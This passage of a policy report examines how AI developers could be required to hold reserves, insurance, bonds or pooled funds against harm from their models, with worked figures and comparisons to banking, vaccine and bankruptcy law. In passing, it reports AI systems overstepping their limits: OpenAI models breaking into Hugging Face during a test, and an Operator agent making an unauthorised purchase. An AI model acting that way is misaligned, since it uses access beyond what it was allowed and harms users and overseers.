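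Any outsider depends on the information the company provides. Dell admitted in its 2007 annual report that staff had deliberately given auditors incorrect or incomplete information in a number of instances. An estimator for an AI developer should therefore draw its own sample from the logs and choose some of the tests.

### What formulas fix and what they miss

A formula can set a floor below which no estimate may go. Bank regulators went further and replaced the estimates altogether.

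Banks must hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems, legal penalties and similar events. Under rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 2004, a bank could, with its regulator's approval, use its own model to calculate the amount. The model had to estimate the yearly loss that the bank would exceed only once in a thousand years. Banks generally needed only five years of their own loss data, and they filled the gaps with other banks' losses and imagined scenarios. Small choices about the rarest losses could greatly change the result, as the choice between 1% and 0.2% does for the example developer.

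The committee proposed abolishing these models in 2016 and did so in December 2017. It had concluded that they were too complex and that banks' results were not comparable, which undermined confidence in the capital figures. Some of the variation may have been honest, but regulators couldn't use the figures without knowing whether a bank was safer or just more optimistic.

The replacement starts with a measure of the bank's size that it takes from its income and expenses. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the next €29 billion by 15% and anything above that by 18%. For a bank whose measure is €10 billion, the result is €120 million + €1.35 billion, or €1.47 billion. The committee's formula then adjusts for past losses. It compares this result with 15 times the bank's average yearly loss over ten years and multiplies the capital by

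ln(e − 1 + (loss figure ÷ size figure)^0.8)

If the bank loses an average of €98 million a year, the two figures are equal, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank holds €1.47 billion. If its losses double, the multiplier rises to about 1.24, and if it has no losses, the multiplier falls to about 0.54. National regulators may leave out the adjustment, and the European Union has done so. Two EU banks of the same size therefore need the same capital even if one loses ten times as much as the other.

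A similar formula for AI developers would have the same strengths. A finance chief couldn't reduce the reserve by arguing about safeguards, and an auditor could check it from the accounts. But size is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and, like other charges based on size or revenue, the formula wouldn't account for safety testing or for copies of a published model that other people run. Formulas also become outdated, as the one for dismantling nuclear reactors has, and firms learn to move their business into whichever category has the lowest charge.

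For other risks, bank regulators kept a compromise that could suit AI better. Banks may still use their own models for much of their lending, but once a transition period ends, their total risk figure can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If a formula put the example developer's expected yearly loss at $900 million, the floor would be about $650 million. The developer that claimed $400 million would have to use the floor instead. A developer with good evidence of lower risk could still reduce its figure by up to about $250 million.

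A floor shrinks the reward for bending an estimate but doesn't remove it, since the honest developer still reports $900 million. A floor also needs a good formula, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. With some years of data, a formula based on revenue and use could probably set the floor for routine claims and large suits. For catastrophes, the regulator would have to choose a probability itself and apply it to every developer until someone produced convincing evidence for a different one.

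### Charging for repeated shortfalls

Checks deter little if the penalties for being caught are low. Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct*, observe that the direct penalties for breaking regulations are often small, partly because statutes stop regulators from matching fines to the money at stake. Mylan's $30 million penalty was about 6% of the settlement it had failed to disclose. Lawsuits, publicity and lost customers may cost firms more than the penalties do.

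A charge for under-reserving should exceed what the developer gained. If the example developer kept its fund $500 million too low for five years, it would gain about $150 million by investing that money in its business. If regulators caught only half of such cases, the charge would have to exceed $300 million to make the practice unprofitable. A single shortfall may be bad luck, so regulators should impose the full charge only after a pattern, such as three large misses in five years. After the first miss, the developer could pay the shortfall into the fund, with interest.

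Charging developers only for shortfalls would push them towards reserving too much. In published accounts, that would bring back cookie-jar reserves, which firms build up in good quarters and release to lift profits in bad ones. Over-reserving would do less damage in a trust, because the trustee decides when money leaves and the developer couldn't draw on it to lift its profits. The excess money would sit idle, but a regulator could limit this by returning proven surpluses on a fixed timetable.

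The timing of a charge for under-reserving matters as much as its size. Weak companies have the strongest motive to under-reserve and are least able to pay for it later, much as coal companies near bankruptcy struggled to replace their self-bonds. A regulator would collect more by raising a developer's deposit in the year after each shortfall, while its investors were still willing to fund the increase.

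## Writing the requirement, from the amount to the release of the money

A legislator who wants AI developers to hold money for future harm has few existing laws to copy. Kazakhstan and Russia have written insurance duties into law, but Kazakhstan's is vague and Russia's is narrow. American legislators have so far asked developers for documents and audits.

### Laws and bills so far

Kazakhstan's AI bill originally provided only for voluntary insurance. The Senate sent it back with an amendment making liability insurance mandatory, and the lower house agreed, according to Kupbayeva in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*. But Article 24 of the final text, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides only that insurance of liability for damage caused by AI systems "is carried out in accordance with the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan",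 in the unofficial English translation. It names no insured party, minimum amount or penalty, so any real duty has to come from other legislation. Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, adds that the law doesn't define a developer, distributor or integrator, so it is hard to tell whether a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local company that adapts its model or the system's owner would be liable.

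Russia's duty is clearer but covers only companies in its experimental legal regimes, which let them test new technology under special rules. Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025) explains that since 5 January 2025 these companies have had to insure against harm to other people's life, health or property. When AI causes such harm, the regulator must appoint a commission to establish what happened, and the commission's conclusion can lead to the company's suspension from the regime.

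Vietnam has decided who pays for harm but doesn't require anyone to set money aside. Under its *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Viet Nam News and in force since 1 March 2026, a business that deploys a high-risk system must compensate victims even if it followed every rule. It can ask the developer for reimbursement only if the two have agreed to this. The law's article on compensation doesn't mention insurance.

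No American statute appears to require AI developers to hold insurance or other financial assurance for their models' harms, and no leading bill is known to propose it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the discussion draft that preceded it asked large developers for plans, reports and audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). An Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would leave developers little to insure by freeing them from liability for critical harms if they published their safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

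Federal policy in late 2026 relies on lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules. After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, a new White House task force told developers to "remedy any and all harm" from their models. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Both steps would increase what developers owe, but neither would set aside money to pay it.

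The closest American precedent is California's rule for self-driving cars. Before testing them on public roads, a manufacturer must show that it has $5 million of coverage through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The amount is tiny compared with the sums at issue here, but unlike Kazakhstan's article, the rule specifies who must comply, how much they must cover and when the duty starts.

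### Who must hold the money

A drafter can select companies by computing power, revenue, capability or type of use.

**Computing power** is the easiest to check before release, because a developer knows how much it used in training. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Illinois General Assembly bill covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the price halves every two years. In four years the same training run would cost $25 million, while $100 million would buy 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The operations test would then cover smaller and smaller firms, and the dollar test would add none, because any model above the dollar threshold would already be above the operations threshold. A drafter who wants the rule to apply only to the largest developers should therefore include a way to change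 the threshold. Under the federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, lawmakers would decide when and how to change it.

**Revenue** is easy to audit, and California's SB 53 uses it. According to the law firm Taft, the law requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Exempting small firms from paperwork is reasonable, but the same exemption in a funding rule would leave out the firms least able to pay. Revenue is better used to set how much a firm contributes to a shared pool than to decide whether it must hold money.

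**Capability** is the criterion most closely tied to the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill, defines the models it covers by what they can do. But someone has to test for the capability, and the developer can dispute the result. Tests can also miss an ability that users discover later.

**Type of use** suits a hospital or a bank better than the maker of a general-purpose model, because such a model has no single use. Kazakhstan has owners sort their AI systems into minimal, medium and high risk by how much damage a failure could do. If money depended on the category, owners would understate the risk of many of their systems.

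For catastrophes, it is probably best to apply the requirement to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to let a regulator add a smaller model that has shown a dangerous ability. Small firms that don't train such models could then rely on ordinary insurance.

### When the duty starts

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of them was unreleased. A duty to hold reserves would have covered that break-in if it started when a developer first let a model act on systems connected to the internet. Most drafters would start the duty on the day of release, which would have left out the unreleased model. Publishing a model's weights needs its own deadline, because a regulator can't later require more money as a condition of continued sales. The federal bill that Biometric Update describes counts an open-source release as deployment and forbids it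 until the developer complies.

It is harder to decide when a new version of a model should change the amount. If every update restarted the process, developers would have a reason to delay safety fixes, but if no update did, a developer could avoid the process by calling a new model an update. A funding law could avoid this problem by resetting each developer's amount on a fixed schedule. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a similar requirement for independent reviews of frontier models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, which in August still needed the agreement of the House and the governor, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI objects that such reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. This objection is weaker against a funding rule, because the regulator could let a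 closed model go on sale and collect the extra money afterwards.

Models already on sale need a transition period. Vietnam's law gave systems already in operation 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time let the government suspend any that seemed likely to cause serious damage.

The penalty for breaking the rule must be larger than the cost of complying. If the example developer has to keep $500 million in government bonds, it gives up $30 million a year. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, so a developer facing one such penalty a year would save $29 million by ignoring the rule. The federal bill's penalty of at least $1 million a day would come to at least $365 million a year.

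Shipping offers a stronger method of enforcement than fines. CSIS describes how nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers that lack liability insurance for spills, collisions and injuries. When the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted. Cloud providers and app stores could likewise refuse to carry a model without proof of funding. But insurers can withdraw cover, as they did for war risks in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, which made the passage too risky for shipowners. The law should therefore accept other instruments as well as insurance, because otherwise releases would stop if insurers left the AI market, whether or not the models were safe.

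### An instrument and an amount for each kind of harm

The example developer's 400 routine claims a year are frequent enough to insure or to pay from cash. A large developer needs no special fund for them, but a start-up that may close within two years needs either a fund or a prepaid insurance policy. The example developer also faces about two large suits a year at $150 million each, and a $600 million trust would cover four. A surety bond suits continuing duties, such as monitoring and keeping logs, because the regulator may have to hire someone else to do them. Covering a catastrophe takes a combination of insurance, a shared pool and the firm's own assets.

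Each amount should be set differently. The developer can estimate the fund for ordinary claims, provided that a formula sets a minimum and the estimate can be checked against later payments. The bond can be based on contractors' quotes. For catastrophes, the legislature should fix the sum in law, because no regulator can show that a developer's estimate of 0.2% should be 1%.

For the example developer, the $600 million trust would cost $36 million a year in lost earnings, a $75 million bond at 2% would cost $1.5 million, and $500 million of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% would cost $30 million to $50 million. The total would be $67.5 million to $87.5 million a year. Under a pool that collects only after an accident, the developer would pay nothing in advance but would expect to pay an average of $200 million a year for its four rivals' accidents.

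### The layers for a $50 billion catastrophe

Suppose a law, roughly as CSIS proposes, draws on insurance first and an industry pool second, and holds the example developer liable for the rest. After the accident, the other four frontier developers would each pay $5 billion into the pool.

| Layer | Assets keep their value | Disaster halves the firm's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
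| Industry pool | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| The firm's own assets | $29.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Unpaid | $0 | $14.5 billion |
| Total harm | $50 billion | $50 billion |

Under the scheme, the developer has $30 billion in assets and owes $29.5 billion, so it could pay everyone if the assets held their value. If the disaster halved their value to $15 billion, victims would receive $14.5 billion less than they are owed.

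A flaw shared by two developers would be worse. Suppose each causes $50 billion of harm and every developer's assets halve. Each of the three others would owe $5 billion per accident, or $10 billion of the $15 billion it has left. The victims of each accident would receive $0.5 billion from insurance, $15 billion from the pool and $15 billion from the firm at fault. Across both accidents, $39 billion would go unpaid.

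The order in which the layers pay hardly matters in a $50 billion disaster, which uses up nearly all of them, but it matters in a smaller one. If an accident does $10 billion of harm and the pool pays before the firm, the rivals pay $9.5 billion and the firm that caused the accident pays nothing. Either of Friedman's safeguards, using up the firm's assets first or making it repay the pool, would correct this.

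A drafter could narrow the $14.5 billion gap by putting some of the firm's assets in a trust. If $10 billion sits in government bonds and the other $20 billion loses half its value, the firm can pay $20 billion and the gap falls to $9.5 billion. But the trust would cost the firm $600 million a year in lost earnings, and victims would get the extra $5 billion in only one year out of 100, or $50 million a year on average.

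It would be cheaper for the government to pay the $14.5 billion and recover it from the industry afterwards through a levy. Over ten years, before interest, that is $1.45 billion a year, or about $360 million for each of the four surviving developers. The levy has to be in the law before the disaster, because afterwards the developers would say they could not afford it, and some might be right.

### When the money pays out

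Waiting for a court judgment matches the payment to what the developer legally owes, but victims may wait years for it. A measurable trigger, as in a catastrophe bond, pays sooner but can fail to release money for a real harm. The definition of a catastrophe also determines which layers of funding become available. A disaster that seriously injured 60 people would count under the Massachusetts proposal, whose threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, but not under the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, which requires 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries.

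A no-fault fund pays people for harm whether or not anyone was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) treats it as one of three approaches to harm from AI agents, alongside lawsuits and immunity for companies that accept audits. The United States has run such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. Congress created it after lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market.

The vaccine fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. An injured person must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer. The fund presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if an official table lists the injury and it began within the table's time limit, such as four hours for severe allergic shock. The fund pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, plus medical costs and lost earnings.

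By early 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme, had counted about 28,000 petitions. Special masters, who act as judges in these cases, had found about 12,000 people eligible for compensation and dismissed about 13,000 claims. The programme had paid out more than $5 billion, or over $400,000 for each successful claim. The law gives the special masters 240 days to decide, but many cases take years, particularly when the injury isn't on the table.

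An AI fund could easily copy the tax. If the example developer's models answered 300 billion requests a year, a tax of a tenth of a cent per request would raise $300 million. That would pay for 1,200 claims at $250,000 each, three times the developer's present number, which leaves room for claims from people who can't prove carelessness today.

The table of injuries would be harder to copy. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on groceries for a *Washington Post* reporter who had never authorised the purchase. A fund can settle a claim like that from a log in minutes, and its table could list "payment without the user's approval" as a compensable injury. But a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot has many possible causes and no obvious time limit. A no-fault fund would therefore work best for small, well-recorded losses and leave the most serious cases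 to the courts.

Vaccine makers also got legal protection in return, and the Supreme Court decided in 2011 that the act bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. AI developers would probably ask for the same protection, and a legislator should be slow to grant it. A flat tax on requests charges careless and careful developers the same rate, so without lawsuits the scheme would not reward care. The fund could keep the right to recover its payments from a developer that a court finds careless.

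For a catastrophe, the law could combine these methods. The insurance layer would make emergency payments within days, without any admission of fault, and a court would deduct them from any later awards.

### Who ranks first in a bankruptcy

The gap is $14.5 billion only if victims receive everything the developer has left. In an ordinary American bankruptcy, they would share it with other unsecured creditors. Suppose the developer has $15 billion, owes victims $29.5 billion after insurance and the pool have paid, and owes suppliers and unsecured lenders another $29.5 billion. Victims would get half of the $15 billion, and the gap would grow to $22 billion.

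Congress could rank AI victims above ordinary creditors. It has done this for people killed or injured by drunk drivers, although those victims' claims come near the end of the priority list. The change would bring the gap back to $14.5 billion, unless lenders held collateral. If lenders had first claim on $5 billion of the assets, victims could collect at most $10 billion.

Suppliers and lenders would respond by charging more or demanding collateral, which would weaken the reform. But they can check the developer's safety record before dealing with it, a choice victims don't have. A state legislature can't make this change, because federal law sets the order of payment in bankruptcy. A state that wants to protect victims should instead require money that stays outside the bankrupt company, such as an irrevocable trust, a surety bond or an insurance policy that pays victims directly.

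People whose injuries surface after a developer goes bankrupt need someone to represent them in the bankruptcy case. In 1994 Congress wrote bankruptcy rules for asbestos companies that address this problem. A court appoints a representative for future victims, and a trust pays them as they fall ill. An AI law could require the same for any developer that fails while people can still use its models.

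### Victims in other countries

Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim didn't proceed, but it raised questions about which country's court would hear it and whose law would apply. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, and countries differ greatly in the damages they award and in whether local insurers could pay them.

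A no-fault fund can avoid much of this. Tran describes how Covax, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, had a single compensation scheme that covered people even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Financing such a scheme with a levy on developers would avoid Tran's objection to spending public money on private AI, though that objection is weaker where governments are closely involved, as in official test regimes.

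The rules of a national pool have to specify whether foreigners can claim. Suppose $30 billion of the $50 billion of harm happens in the United States and $20 billion elsewhere, and the three layers can pay $35.5 billion. If all victims have equal priority, each gets 71 cents on the dollar. If Americans are paid first, they recover everything, and the others share $5.5 billion, or 27.5 cents on the dollar. American legislators would find the second rule easier to pass. Other governments could respond by requiring developers that sell in their markets to hold money there. That would be fair but would split the pool into smaller ones.

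Victims also need a way to sue foreign developers and collect from them. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States, whom victims could serve with a lawsuit. If registration also required a bond or insurance policy payable in the United States, victims would have money to collect there.

### When the developer gets the money back

Nobody knows how long AI harm takes to surface, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Legal time limits give some guidance. The EU directive's ten-year limit extends to 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, if a person was harmed in the fifth year after a model's weights were released and discovered the injury two years later, they could sue until the thirteenth year.

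If a fund pays everything back on a fixed date, late victims lose out, but if it pays nothing back for 25 years, money sits idle. A better rule combines a schedule with a test of the claims still to come. Suppose a trust holds $100 million for a model's ordinary claims two years after the developer has retired it:

| Years since retirement | Least the trust must keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | $100 million |
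| 3 to 5 | $50 million |
| 6 to 10 | $20 million |
| More than 10 | Open claims only |

Until the tenth year, the trust must also keep at least 125% of an independent estimate of unpaid claims. If that estimate is $48 million at the start of the third year, the trust keeps $60 million and returns $40 million instead of the $50 million that the schedule alone would have allowed. Mining regulators can return most of a bond early because the most expensive work comes first, but claims against a model may come late. If the developer has published the weights, the schedule should start only when evidence suggests that few people still use the model.

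Insurance can fail at the same point. Many liability policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If a developer retired its last model and stopped paying premiums, its policy would not cover later claims for harm it had already caused. The law should require the developer to buy an extension, called tail cover, before it closes.

A buyer that acquires only a developer's model, rather than the whole company, may not inherit the developer's debts. An early text of New York's RAISE Act on the New York State Senate site addressed this by transferring the developer's duties to anyone who acquires full rights to a frontier model. A developer could get around such wording by keeping a minor right and selling everything else, which would leave the duties with a seller that no longer had the income to meet them. To prevent this, the law could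 hold both companies responsible and return the seller's money only after the buyer has put up its own.

### A checklist for a draft rule

Kazakhstan's article would fail most of these questions as it stands.

1. Does it cover a firm with a dangerous model and little revenue?
2. Must the money be in place before the model acts on outside systems, and before anyone publishes its weights?
3. Does the amount depend on something the developer can't change by itself, such as a contractor's quote or a sum in the statute?
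4. Could the insurers, rivals or trustees still pay if the value of AI companies halved?
5. Can the developer's other creditors reach the money if it fails?
6. Can a victim get an early payment, and can one who doesn't know which model caused the harm claim at all?
7. Does the money outlast the model's retirement and the company's sale or closure?
8. Does breaking the rule cost more than obeying it?
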